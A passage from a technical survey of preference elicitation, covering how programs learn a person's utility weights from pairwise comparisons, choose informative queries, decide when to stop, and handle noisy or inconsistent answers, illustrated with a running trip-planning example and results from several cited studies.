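If all answers are correct, the final weights are within ε of the true ones after both vectors are rescaled to length one, and the expected number of questions has a known limit.

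Wrong answers are a bigger problem for sieving than for a single cut, because the algorithm multiplies and adds answers to draw its conclusions. To infer that B beats A from the comparison of B and C, it multiplies that answer by 2.5. If the traveller had chosen B although C was better by 0.01, the inference could be wrong by 0.025. Zilberstein and colleagues cap the sum of these multipliers, at 4 in their study. This limits the error, but the algorithm then eliminates fewer plans per round, so the proven bound on the number of questions no longer automatically applies.

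### Simulations of the hybrid algorithm

Before using the hybrid in their study of heart allocation, Zilberstein and colleagues tested it on simulated people, using six features. For each accuracy target, they ran every method on the same 20 random weight vectors, with a limit of 250 questions.

Random pairs never reached the target within that budget. Sieving alone needed more than 100 questions for the stricter targets, while cutting planes needed at most about 50 and varied less. The hybrid needed fewer questions than sieving alone, cutting planes, or a method based on minimax regret. It needed almost exactly as many as the algorithm of Ge and colleagues, which Zilberstein and colleagues call *attribute-wise binary search*.

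The comparison with minimax regret is about learning weights, not choosing a plan. To make the methods comparable, the researchers calculated regret over all hypothetical plans of length one, where regret equals half the squared distance between the estimated and true weights. Reaching an accuracy of 0.05 therefore means reducing regret to 0.00125. A program that only had to choose among five trips could stop much sooner.

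They also tested the methods with noisy answers at a target of 0.05. The simulated person added a random error between −δ and δ to the utility of one plan before comparing it with the other. Attribute-wise binary search lost the most accuracy as δ grew, and the hybrid's error was 30% lower. This was a major reason for choosing the hybrid, since the two methods need about the same number of questions when answers are correct.

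The hybrid still made large errors at the highest noise level, δ = 0.1. The researchers report an error below 0.35, a bound seven times the target. For a traveller whose true speed-to-cheapness ratio is 1.5, an error of 0.35 would mean an estimate of about 0.73 or 4.2. An estimate of 0.73 would make A the best of the original four trips, and an estimate of 4.2 would make D the best. The simulated people also never chose a plan that was worse by more than δ, so the result doesn't show how the methods cope with slips.

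### Giving each weight vector a probability

Bayesian methods replace the boundary of the region with a gradual change in probability. They start with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each weight vector before the first question. After each answer, they multiply the probability of every weight vector by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer. They then rescale the results to sum to one. The new probabilities form the *posterior*:

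posterior ∝ prior × product of the chances of the answers

Suppose the traveller's speed weight can be only 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, each with a prior probability of 25%. The chances come from the Bradley-Terry model with a reliability of 10 or 100, the two higher levels in the earlier table of reliability. After the four answers, the posteriors are:

| Speed weight | Agrees with all answers? | Posterior, reliability 10 | Posterior, reliability 100 | Best trip |
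|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | no | 0.3% | below 0.01% | A |
| 0.4 | no | 8.3% | below 0.01% | A |
| 0.6 | yes | 40.2% | 89.2% | B |
| 0.8 | no | 51.2% | 10.8% | D |

With a reliability of 10, the most probable speed weight is 0.8, which contradicts one of the answers. A traveller with this weight should prefer D to B, but only by 0.02, so choosing B is an easy mistake. A weight of 0.8 also makes the other three answers more likely than a weight of 0.6 does. With a reliability of 100, even this small mistake is unlikely, and the posterior is much closer to the region of consistent weights.

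The logistic function is never exactly zero, so no answer can reduce a weight vector's probability to zero. In *Preference Construction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this a main advantage of the Bayesian approach, because a mistaken answer can't exclude the true weights. The prior can still exclude them. In this example, a speed weight of 0.7 had a prior probability of zero, so no answer can raise its probability.

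The planner can average over the possible weights instead of choosing the most probable ones. Under linear utility, a plan's expected utility equals its utility under the average weights. With a reliability of 10, the average speed weight is 0.68, which gives B an expected utility of 0.67 and D 0.65. B is the best choice on average, although it has only a 40% chance of being the traveller's favourite. Its expected regret is 0.016.

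### Sampling and its cost

Four candidate weights are enough for an illustration but not for a real problem. With six features, five weights are free to vary, and a grid with 20 values for each would have up to 3.2 million points. The posterior also has no simple formula when the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, so programs approximate it.

One approach draws a sample of weight vectors. In a common version, the program starts from some weights and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It accepts any change that raises the posterior, and accepts a change that lowers it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old. After many steps, the program has visited each part of the weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. The program uses only ratios of posterior values, so it never has to calculate the total used for rescaling. Wang and colleagues say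 that such methods can need tens of thousands of steps, and the program has to update the sample after every answer.

They use *variational inference* instead. They choose a simpler family of distributions and adjust the parameters to find the member closest to the posterior. This replaces sampling with optimisation and takes less than a second. They need that speed because their program looks several questions ahead, and each possible sequence of answers requires its own posterior. However, the simpler distribution may have the wrong shape, and this kind of approximation tends to be too narrow, which makes the program overconfident.

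Updating the posterior is only part of the computation. In 2016, Teso and colleagues tested three Bayesian methods that all needed a complete list of the possible plans, and one of them also kept 50,000 weight vectors. The methods soon became impractical as the number of plans grew, and Teso and colleagues considered a PC configuration problem with more than 700,000 options far too large for these methods. The limits came partly from how the methods chose queries. A program can also draw the weights first and then use an ordinary solver to find the best plan under their average, which requires no list.

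### What each method can certify

The methods differ in what they can guarantee when they stop. All of them assume that utility is linear in the features.

| Method | What it can certify | Limit on questions known in advance? | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | Largest possible loss from the chosen plan | no | Correct answers, no new plans |
| Cutting planes through the analytic centre | Largest possible error in the weights | no | Correct answers, or mistakes only on gaps up to δ |
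| Wei and colleagues' perpendicular cuts | Largest possible error in the weights | yes | Correct answers |
| Hybrid of cutting planes and sieving | Largest possible error in the weights | yes, on average | Correct answers |
| Bayesian posterior | Probability of losing more than a given amount | no | A suitable prior and model of answers |

A guarantee on the accuracy of the weights also applies to plans that don't exist yet. If the estimated weights are within ε of the true ones, the estimated utility of any plan with a feature vector of length one is off by at most ε. Zilberstein and colleagues wanted this property because the set of feasible allocation policies changes with donor supply and medical practice. Minimax regret is more useful for a planner that makes one choice from a fixed list, because it can stop asking for comparisons while the weights are still very uncertain.

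Calvo Pascual and Mazurek stop when the risk of a serious loss is low enough. To estimate that risk, they add up each rival's probability of beating the current leader by more than the tolerance. The sum is at least as large as the true risk, because cases where several rivals beat the leader by that much are counted more than once.

In the trip example with a reliability of 10, the probability that A beats B by more than 0.05 is 8.7%, and for C it is 0.3%. D never beats B by that much. The sum is 9.0%, so a program with a risk limit of 10% could stop and recommend B. With a tolerance of 0.03, the true risk is still 8.7%, but the sum is 17%. A and C both beat B by more than 0.03 when the speed weight is 0.2 or 0.4, and the sum counts those cases twice. The program would then ask another, unnecessary question.

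This bound still holds when the program chooses each question based on earlier answers, because the program has no other information about the true preferences. In Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's simulations, at most 9.5% of the runs that stopped because of the bound lost more than the tolerance, within the 10% limit. Their method asks for ratios and scores the options directly instead of learning feature weights, so the figure may not carry over to weights learned from plain preferences.

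They also note that the accuracy of the bound depends on how well the prior matches the real preferences and noise. With the traveller's four answers, changing the program's assumed reliability from 10 to 100 raises the probability that B is the best trip from 40% to 89%, and four answers are too few to tell which assumption is right.

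## Choosing which two plans to show next

The traveller answered four queries, but the preferences for B over C and B over D would have been enough to settle the choice. However, both comparisons are close, so under the Bradley-Terry model a traveller with weights (4, 6) gets both right only 39% of the time. The same traveller picks B over A 83% of the time, but that answer doesn't show whether B, C or D is best.

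A program therefore must balance several aims when choosing a query. The answer should be uncertain, or the program learns nothing from it. The person should be able to answer reliably, which is harder when the plans are close in utility. The plans should also be good enough for the answer to affect the final choice. Suppose the program has narrowed the speed weight to between 0.5 and 0.75 and now shows C and D. These two tie at 0.625, so the answer would cut the range in half. But B is the best trip in both halves, and our traveller would answer correctly only 55% of the time.

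Cutting-plane methods look for such ties. This is safe if people never make mistakes, as Wei and colleagues assume, but most of the rules below try to allow for noisy answers.

### Volume removal and information gain

Many of these rules come from robotics, where a program draws a sample of weight vectors from the posterior and uses it to score pairs of robot movements. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues used a rule called *volume removal* in 2017. Let p be the chance that a person with a given weight vector picks the first plan, and let m be the average of p over the sample. The person picks the first plan with probability m, which removes a share 1 − m of the total probability, and picks the second with probability 1 − m, which removes a share m. The expected share removed is therefore

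2m(1 − m)

This score is highest when m is 50%. That can happen when half the weight vectors clearly favour one plan and half clearly favour the other, or when every weight vector is undecided. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that showing the same plan twice gets the highest possible score. They give the example of a robot that can move at any speed up to 10 metres per second and asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

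They recommend choosing the query with the highest *information gain* instead:

h(m) − average of h(p), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The function h is the entropy, in bits, of a choice between two options. It is 1 when the options are equally likely and 0 when the choice is certain. The first term is the uncertainty about the person's answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the person's weights were known. A good query has a high first term and a low second term.

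The table compares the two rules before the traveller's first answer, assuming that the speed weight is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 and that the reliability is 10.

| Query | Average chance of picking the first | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or D | 54% | 0.497 | 0.61 bits |
| A or B | 44% | 0.494 | 0.48 bits |
| B or C | 50% | 0.500 | 0.12 bits |
| B or B | 50% | 0.500 | 0 bits |

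Volume removal ranks the near tie between B and C above the two more informative queries. At a reliability of 100, the first three queries each have an information gain between 0.93 and 1 bit, so the choice between them hardly matters. The advantage of choosing by information gain therefore depends on noise. Even with this method, a program that overestimates a person's reliability will ask questions that are too hard.

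Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people using a real robot. Each person answered 15 queries from each rule in random order. Participants found the information-gain queries significantly easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those queries. All participants had ranked the features beforehand to make their answers more consistent, so other users may answer less reliably.

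### Choosing by regret

Information gain measures what a query reveals about the weights, even when this makes no difference to the plan. Wilde and colleagues instead look for two weight vectors, w and w′, that are both plausible and for which confusing one with the other would be costly. If x is the best plan under w and x′ is the best plan under w′, the program shows the pair with the highest value of

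P(w) P(w′) [(w · x − w · x′) + (w′ · x′ − w′ · x)]

Ellis and colleagues write the rule in this form. Wilde and colleagues use ratios of costs instead of differences in utility. The expression in square brackets adds the regret from choosing x′ when w is correct to the regret from choosing x when w′ is correct.

Before the first answer, this rule selects A and D, the best trips for speed weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The two regrets are 0.50 and 0.40. Plans that are far apart in utility are easy to compare, so the rule tends to produce easy questions without a separate term for difficulty.

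After the traveller's four answers, D and B are the most likely favourites, again assuming a reliability of 10. Asking the traveller to compare them next would provide only 0.04 bits of information because they are so close. Both information gain and maximum regret select A and D again, for a gain of 0.26 bits. A near tie like the one between B and D matters little for a single decision, since choosing the wrong plan would lose at most 0.06 in utility.

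Wilde and colleagues compared their regret rule with information gain on simulated users who answered ten queries. In a driving task with four features, information gain produced more accurate weights, but the resulting paths were about equally good. Users in that task answered 94% of queries correctly under the regret rule and 84% under information gain. With more features, the regret rule found better paths. In a navigation task with 19 features, it found the best path in nearly all trials after five queries, while the average path error with information gain was still about 15% after eight. A drawback of the regret rule is that the program has to find the best plan for every weight vector it considers.

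Ellis and colleagues generalise these rules. The designer chooses a function f(w, w′) that measures how similarly two weight vectors behave, for example whether they rank a set of plans in the same order. The program then selects the query that maximises

Σ P(answer) × average of f(w, w′) after that answer

where the sum covers the two possible answers and the average is over pairs of weight vectors from the updated posterior. The query with the highest score is the one expected to leave weight vectors that behave most alike. Information gain is a special case. In one test, simulated users compared comments from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions, and the learned weights then had to rank comments from a philosophy forum. The new rule learned weights that transferred better than those learned with information gain.

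Information gain is still in use, for example by Merker and colleagues, who apply it to queries that direct a person's attention to particular features. Fields outside robotics have been slower to adopt active learning. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) reviews interactive optimisers that learn from indirect feedback, mostly comparisons, and finds that only two use active learning. The others choose queries at random, show a varied selection of current plans, or always ask about the current best plan.

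### Best plan against a different good plan

A program that assembles plans can't score every possible pair, because there are too many. The Choice Perceptron of Dragone and colleagues uses a rule that an ordinary solver can handle. The first plan, y₁, is the one with the highest utility under the current weights. The second is the plan y that maximises

(1 − γ)(w · features of y) + γ(distance from y₁)

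The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in features. Dragone and colleagues set γ to 1/t for query number t, which favours plans that differ from each other in early queries and good plans in later ones.

Suppose the estimated weights stay at (0.4, 0.6), which makes B the first plan. The distance from B is 1.1 for A and 0.4 for both C and D. The program pairs B with A in the first six queries and with C from the seventh query on. The early queries are easy to answer, but they include a poor trip, A. The later queries compare two good trips and are harder to answer because B and C are nearly tied.

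Because each query includes the current best plan, it tests the plan the program would recommend. But comparing that plan only with similar ones may never reveal that a very different plan is better. The distance term reduces this risk, but the term soon becomes small, with γ at only 0.05 by the twentieth query.

### Solver calls and prepared pools

The Choice Perceptron has to solve two planning problems for each query. Dragone and colleagues limited the time for choosing a query to 20 seconds in their larger experiments. Defresne and colleagues avoid the wait by preparing 10,000 random plans before the session and choosing pairs from this pool. They need a solver only at the end, to find the best plan under the learned weights. The table shows the average time in seconds to select one query.

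| Task | SetMargin | Choice Perceptron | Prepared pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC configuration | 1.9 | 0.54 | 0.004 |
| Route with 10 stops | not applicable | 0.24 | 0.001 |
| Route with 20 stops | not applicable | 52.2 | 0.004 |
| Route with 100 stops | not applicable | over 300 | 0.050 |

Preparing the pool took less than 20 minutes even for 100 stops, because the plans in it are *relaxed*, meaning they may break some of the problem's rules. In the routing task, for instance, each stop offers a prize and a valid route has to collect a minimum total. A route that collects too little is invalid, but a dispatcher can still say whether they prefer it to another route. A set of disconnected loops would be useless because nobody could judge it as a route.

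For PC configuration, Defresne and colleagues also tested a pool of about 60,000 valid configurations. Average regret was 1.9%, compared with 2.2% for the relaxed pool, a difference that could be due to chance. The valid pool took 9.5 seconds to prepare, compared with 0.3 seconds for the relaxed pool. So at least for this task, a program can learn people's weights from their comparisons of infeasible plans.

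A pool can also speed up older rules. On routes with 20 stops, the Choice Perceptron's rule applied to the relaxed pool had an average regret of 2.9%, compared with 1.4% for the complete method of Defresne and colleagues. The two methods also updated their weights differently, so the difference in regret may not come only from the choice of queries. For routes with 100 stops, the paper reports only selection times, so it is unclear how well random plans work when nearly all of them are far from the best.

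*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) describes a similar change in robotics. The first methods constructed each query from a continuous range of movements, and participants in one study complained about the speed. Later programs selected from movements generated in advance. Biyik and colleagues also choose several queries at once, so several people can answer in parallel. The program can't use the answer to one query to choose another in the same batch, so it has to pick queries that are both informative and different from each other. Otherwise, it may ask almost the same question several times.

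A program can also add to its pool during the session. In *Feedback-Guided Intention Scheduling for BDI Agents*, Dann, Thangarajah and Li (2023) describe a program that learns preferences between schedules for software agents that pursue several goals. It draws pairs from its pool, learns from the answers, and then adds new schedules based on the preferences learned so far. Although it draws the pairs at random, the pool gradually fills with plans the person is likely to want. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) returns to building queries directly, on the grounds that searching a pool can be inefficient. It also offers approximations for when only a fixed set of options exists.

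### Disagreement within an ensemble

Choosing from a pool also allows scores that a solver would find difficult to optimise. Defresne and colleagues keep an *ensemble* of 25 weight vectors, which start from different random values and learn from the same answers. They score each plan by

UCB(y) = (1 − γ) μ(y) + γ σ(y)

where μ is the plan's average utility across the ensemble and σ is the variance. UCB stands for *upper confidence bound*, a kind of score that favours options that look good or whose value is still uncertain. As in the Choice Perceptron, γ is 1/t, so the emphasis shifts from uncertain plans to good ones.

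For an ensemble of three vectors with speed weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, B has the highest average utility, 0.64. D has the highest variance, with utilities ranging from 0.42 to 0.74. C has a utility of 0.6 under all three vectors, so its variance is zero.

Defresne and colleagues tested each part of the score on PC configuration, with 20 simulated users and the relaxed pool. They counted a user as satisfied if the user was indifferent between the final plan and their true best one.

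| Score | Average regret | Queries to reach 10% regret | Satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance only | 8.0% | 78 | 45% |
| Mean only | 2.7% | 55 | 60% |
| Mean and variance | 2.2% | 50 | 80% |

The variance alone did much worse than the mean alone, so asking about good plans matters more for choosing a plan than asking about uncertain ones. The benefit of combining the mean and variance is less certain, because the regrets of 2.7% and 2.2% each have a standard error of 0.2 points and the difference in satisfaction is only four users.

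The score rates plans one at a time, but the value of a query depends on the pair. Suppose the pool contains a trip with features (0.1, 0.8). It is as expensive as D and slower, so D is better for anyone who values speed. Utility estimates for both trips vary widely across the ensemble, but all its members rank D higher, so asking the person to compare the two would be useless. The two highest-scoring plans are also likely to be very similar.

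On the routing task, Defresne and colleagues group the pool into five clusters of plans with similar features. For each query, the program picks two clusters at random and shows the highest-scoring plan from each. Without the clusters, both plans would have come from the same cluster in 98.3% of the selected pairs. Removing the clusters also raised the share of pairs to which users were indifferent from 0.7% to 8.0%, raised average regret from 0.5% to 13.5%, and lowered the share of satisfied users from 100% to 40%.

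This effect is far larger than the effect of adding the variance on the other task. With the same refitted weights, the Choice Perceptron's queries led to a regret of only 1.4%, so the ensemble score without clusters was much worse than the rule it was meant to replace. The paper doesn't try random plans from two different clusters, a test that would show how much the score contributes once the pairs are varied.

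### Avoiding dominated pairs

A solver that looks for the second-best plan often returns the best plan with a small flaw added, such as the same route with a detour, so the person's answer is obvious. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, by Marco Foschini and colleagues, found that the Choice Perceptron often produced such pairs after a few queries, when γ had become small. Their method, MACHOP, requires the second plan to be better than the first on at least one feature. In simulations, this requirement significantly reduced regret in seven of the eight combinations of two puzzle types and four ways of scaling the features.

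They also changed how the program measures the distance between plans. The Choice Perceptron counts a difference in any feature equally, while MACHOP multiplies the difference in feature i by

uᵢ = qᵢ + 2√(log|Q| / Nᵢ)

Here |Q| is the number of queries so far, and Nᵢ is the number in which the two plans differed on feature i. qᵢ is the share of those Nᵢ queries in which the person chose the plan that was better on that feature. The first term gives more weight to features that seem important, and the second gives more weight to features that few queries have tested. A feature on which the two plans have never differed gets infinite weight, so the program tests it as soon as it can.

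For example, suppose one feature has differed in 16 of the first 20 queries, and the person chose the plan that was better on that feature 12 times. Its weight is 0.75 + 0.87 = 1.62. If another feature has differed in only four queries, and the person chose the plan that was better on it twice, its weight is 0.50 + 1.73 = 2.23. The program therefore puts more emphasis on the second feature, although the first looks more important so far.

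With simulated users, this weighting reduced regret by about 40% on both kinds of puzzle compared with the unweighted distance. Multiplying by the learned weights instead helped on Sudoku but not on logic-grid puzzles. The complete method, MACHOP, reduced average relative regret from 2.0 to 0.4 on Sudoku and from 3.8 to 0.9 on logic-grid puzzles, where a value of 1 means that an explanation is twice as bad for the user as the best one. MACHOP also scales features locally, so some of this gain may come from the scaling rather than the choice of queries.

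A few very bad runs of the Choice Perceptron strongly affect the averages on the logic-grid puzzles. Its worst run had a regret of 27.4, compared with 3.8 for MACHOP's worst. The medians were much closer, at 0.88 for the Choice Perceptron and 0.58 for MACHOP, so MACHOP's main benefit on these puzzles may be preventing very bad runs.

MACHOP could take more than a minute to select a query because it searched for explanations of every empty cell. When Foschini and colleagues fixed the order of the cells in advance, the average time fell from 35.6 to 12.5 seconds for Sudoku and from 49.2 to 8.3 seconds for logic-grid puzzles. However, average regret rose by more than 40% for both types of puzzle.

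Thirty people then tried both methods on Sudoku, answering up to 50 queries with each. After 10, 30 and 50 queries, the researchers used the learned weights to explain the 56 steps of a new puzzle. For each step, participants chose between the learned explanation and the one that used the fewest facts and rules, a baseline that requires no queries. The table shows how often they chose the learned explanation.

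| Queries answered | MACHOP | Choice Perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.2% | 16.2% |
| 30 | 70.7% | 44.8% |
| 50 | 72.6% | 38.8% |

After 10 queries, participants preferred the baseline's explanations to MACHOP's 52.2% of the time and to the Choice Perceptron's 63.3% of the time, and had no preference in the remaining cases. At that point, ignoring the answers and using the baseline would have worked better. MACHOP overtook the baseline somewhere between 10 and 30 queries, and another 20 queries added little.

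The Choice Perceptron got worse between 30 and 50 queries and ended slightly behind the baseline, which participants chose 42.5% of the time. Foschini and colleagues suspect that it focused too much on plans it already rated highly. At both 30 and 50 queries, no participant chose the Choice Perceptron's explanations more often than MACHOP's.

This is stronger evidence than the simulations, because the participants' preferences didn't have to follow any formula. MACHOP took only 1.4 to 3.0 seconds to generate each query, since real people's preferences led to simpler explanations than the simulated users' preferences did. But each participant judged around 400 pairs in 45 to 90 minutes, and few people would do that to set up a planner.

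### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of queries. Defresne and colleagues used 100 because earlier experiments had, and they suggest a rule that adapts to the problem as future work. In their results, PC configuration needed more than twice as many queries as the ten-stop routes to bring average regret below 10%, so one number doesn't suit every task. Dann and colleagues set a limit but also let the user stop once they are satisfied with the new schedules the program produces after each round of questions. This requires no statistics, but people may settle for a schedule because they haven't seen a better one.

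A program can also stop when all the remaining weight vectors lead to the same plan, as they do once the traveller has preferred B to both C and D. When answers are noisy, it can check whether the weight vectors in an ensemble all lead to the same plan. However, these vectors are all learned from the same answers, so one mistaken answer can skew them all in the same way.

Full agreement is stricter than necessary when the competing plans are almost equally good. A program can instead stop when the minimax regret or the risk of a serious loss is small enough. The regret rule of Wilde and colleagues offers a similar check. If the expression in square brackets is below 0.05 for every pair of plausible weight vectors, the best plan under any one of them has a regret below 0.05 under any other.

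Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for the effort of answering from each question's information gain, and stop asking when no question has a positive result. They prove that this rule is optimal. A question can't be expected to provide more information after other answers than it would now, so if no single question is worth the effort, no series of questions is either. After the traveller's four answers, the best available question provides 0.26 bits, so the program should stop if the penalty is larger than that. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) notes that the proof applies only to information gain and doesn't easily extend to volume removal.

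A stopping rule based on information gain requires deciding how many bits justify a minute of the person's time, which is hard. Because the rule counts information about the weights, it may continue the queries after the choice of plan is settled. This makes sense if the planner will reuse the weights on new problems, but for a single decision a limit on regret is more useful. Either rule can fail if the program's estimate of how reliably the person answers is wrong, so it is sensible to set a maximum number of queries as well.

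## When a user's answers conflict

The traveller preferred trip C to trip A in the second query. Suppose the traveller compares the same trips a week later and prefers A. How the program should respond depends on why the answer changed. If the traveller likes both trips about equally, neither answer matters much. If the new answer was a mistake, the program should mostly ignore it, and if the traveller's priorities have changed, it should mostly ignore the old answers.

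### Causes of conflict

| Cause | Sign in the answers | Can one fixed utility represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Near tie | Answers vary, but only on close pairs | Yes, with response noise |
| Slip | Occasional wrong answers, even on clear pairs | Yes, with a constant chance of error |
| Presentation | Answers depend on position, wording or the other options shown | Only with extra terms for the presentation |
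| Change of mind | Answers agree within a period but not between periods | No, each period needs its own weights |
| Cycle | The person keeps preferring A to B, B to C and C to A | No |
| Unsuitable features | Answers are stable, but no weights fit them | Yes, with other features |

If a user prefers plan A to B, B to C and C to A, the answers form a cycle that no utility function, linear or not, can fit. The utility gaps U(A) − U(B), U(B) − U(C) and U(C) − U(A) add up to zero, so they can't all be positive.

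A perfectly consistent person's answers can also conflict with linear utility. Suppose the traveller always ranks B first, A second and C last. A mixture of 40% A and 60% B has features (0.6, 0.56). C, at (0.6, 0.6), is just as cheap and slightly faster, so no non-negative weights can rank C below both A and B. The traveller may dislike compromises, which an extra feature could represent.

Adding an option can change how people choose among the existing ones. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, give a hypothetical example in which 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. When the London trip without coffee is added, the share choosing London with coffee rises to 40%. The Bradley-Terry model can't produce this result, because in it a new option can only reduce the shares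 of the others. Showing two plans at a time avoids this effect, but people may still favour the plan on the left or the feature at the top of the list.

### How often people change their answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions of 60 pairs over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

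Stability is the share of a person's answers that matched the choice they made more often. In the second study, it was 99.0 to 99.6% for three pairs on which almost everyone agreed, and 85.8 to 87.9% for three contested pairs. Forty-seven of the 52 people changed an answer at least once.

The changes fit the near-tie explanation well. Boerstler and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry weights for each person and found that answers to the contested pairs were more stable when the estimated utility gap was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The number of differing features mattered less, since one of the clear pairs differed in all five features and still had 99% stability. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause either. On one contested pair, answers against a person's usual choice took longer on average than the others, at 13.7 seconds versus 9.1.

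Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with eight features, including life years gained, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Each session again had 60 pairs, and six of these appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest repeated pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the two hardest, four features favoured each patient.

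On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, with higher rates on harder pairs. This measure understates how unsure people are, because it counts whichever answer is more frequent as the usual one. Someone who answered the same pair six times by tossing a coin would depart from their usual answer only 34% of the time on average.

Keswani and colleagues looked for changes in people's priorities by fitting a separate logistic model to each session's answers and comparing the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs. Models from sessions further apart in time tended to agree less, but the trend was weak (rank correlation −0.12). Some people relied increasingly on their most important feature, and others kept shifting weight between features.

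They then divided people at the median for the stability of their answers and again for the stability of their fitted models. This put 147 people above both medians and 153 below both. When a Bradley-Terry model with a neural network as its utility was trained on 80% of a person's answers, its error rate on the rest was 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group. A GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's answers had a gap of 5 points, but its predictions were worse for every group. In three of four tests, errors for the less stable people also increased with the number of queries since training.

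These results don't show how much of the instability comes from people changing their minds. People who often give different answers to the same question are harder to predict even if their weights never change. Estimates from sixty answers also contain error, so two sessions would produce different models even for a person with fixed weights.

Boerstler and colleagues tried to allow for estimation error by simulating someone who follows a strict rule and never makes mistakes. Models fitted to this simulated person's answers from different sessions agreed on 88.6% of pairs, compared with 79.6% for the real participants. The researchers concluded that people may change how they decide. But the simulated person had no near ties, and a real person with fixed weights and some response noise would also fall below 88.6%. The decline over time is better evidence of change, because constant noise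 wouldn't cause it, but the decline is small. All of these studies lasted about two weeks or less and used laypeople with nothing at stake.

### Are the cycles real?

Random errors can also produce a cycle in someone's answers when A, B and C are nearly tied. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to distinguish these cycles from ones that reflect nontransitive preferences. People usually take longer over close choices, so a cycle caused by random errors should contain at least one slow answer.

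A reanalysis of two experiments in which people chose repeatedly between lotteries found that the majority choices broke transitivity in 20.6% of the possible cycles in the first experiment and 15.4% in the second. Every choice was faster than the person's median in 54% of these violations in the first experiment and 90% in the second. Noise is unlikely to explain the violations in which every choice was this fast.

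The typical conflict was between a series of small trade-offs and a single large one. People repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize, which returned them to the gamble they had started with. Similarly, a traveller might pay €5 to save five minutes several times in a row, but refuse to pay €50 to save fifty.

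A user's choices can form a cycle even when they follow a sensible rule. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler et al., 2016) describes a fund manager who always picks the portfolio more likely to have the higher return. Portfolio A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 2/3, but C beats A with probability 5/9.

*Risky decision making*, by contrast, found that very few participants, if any, had truly cyclical preferences after allowing for random errors. It tested for cycles that people might produce by simplifying some choices between lotteries but not others. The two results are compatible, because the experiments used different lotteries and looked for different cycles. It seems reasonable for a planner to treat a single cycle as noise unless it recurs when the comparisons are repeated.

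### How each learner reacts

If the traveller says that A beats C after the four original answers, the learners respond very differently:

| Learner | Result after all five answers | Best trip |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent weights | None remain | None |
| Consistent weights with a tolerance of 0.12 | Speed weight from 0.345 to 0.6 | A, B or C |
| Preference perceptron, one pass from zero | (−0.4, 0.7) | D |
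| Structured perceptron, repeated passes | Never settles | A, B or C |
| Max-margin with slack | (0.545, 0.455) | C |
| Bradley-Terry, λ = 0.01 | (2.65, 4.04) | B |

When answers conflict, no weights fit all of them, so a method that keeps only consistent weights has none left to base a recommendation on. Allowing for small mistakes can restore some weights, but only a large enough tolerance keeps the true ones. If a traveller's true weights are (0.4, 0.6), C is better than A by 0.12, so choosing A over C is a mistake of that size. With a tolerance below 0.12, the program finds either no weights or a range that excludes the true ones. The cutting-plane simulations described earlier avoided this problem because their simulated people never made a mistake larger than the tolerance.

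The preference perceptron adds (−0.3, 0.4) to the weights for the old answer and (0.3, −0.4) for the new one. These updates cancel, so the weights end up the same as if the user had never compared A and C.

The structured perceptron keeps updating its weights, which repeat every eleven passes from the end of the ninth pass. At the end of each pass in this cycle, A is best five times, C three times and B twice, with one tie between B and C. A is best so often because "A beats C" is the last answer in the list, so every pass ends by correcting the weights to fit it.

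In coactive learning, contradictory feedback adds a permanent term to the regret bound. Suppose α is 1/3 and, in one round out of ten, the traveller returns A when shown D, a response with a slack of 0.12. The average slack is then 0.012, so the bound never falls below 0.012 ÷ 1/3 = 0.036. Shivaswamy and Joachims found that regret settled above zero in their experiments with noisy feedback.

Max-margin learning uses its slack variables to accommodate the conflict, but the resulting compromise makes C the best trip. Under the Bradley-Terry fit, B is still the best trip, but with less certainty. With the same penalty of λ = 0.01, the predicted chance that the traveller prefers B to A falls from 96% to 75%. The conflict also makes the estimate finite even without a penalty.

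Bayesian learners also become less certain about the answers, but not necessarily about which plan is best. In the earlier example with four possible speed weights and a reliability of 10, the contradictory answer raises the probability that B is the best trip from 40% to 53%. It makes it less likely that the traveller cares very strongly about speed, which mainly lowers the probability that D is best.

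### What slips do to the weights

The Bradley-Terry model expects mistakes on close pairs and hardly any on clear ones. Slips occur on both. If a person's intended answer flips with probability e, and the model gives a probability of p without slips, the chance of observing that answer is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

Suppose 10% of answers flip at random. A plan that the person would choose 99% of the time wins 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.99 = 89.2% of the time, and one they would choose 60% of the time wins 58%. These look like modest changes, but a Bradley-Terry learner works with the logarithm of the odds, which under the model equals the utility gap:

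| Chance without slips | Chance with 10% slips | Utility gap without slips | Apparent gap with slips |
|---|---|---|---|
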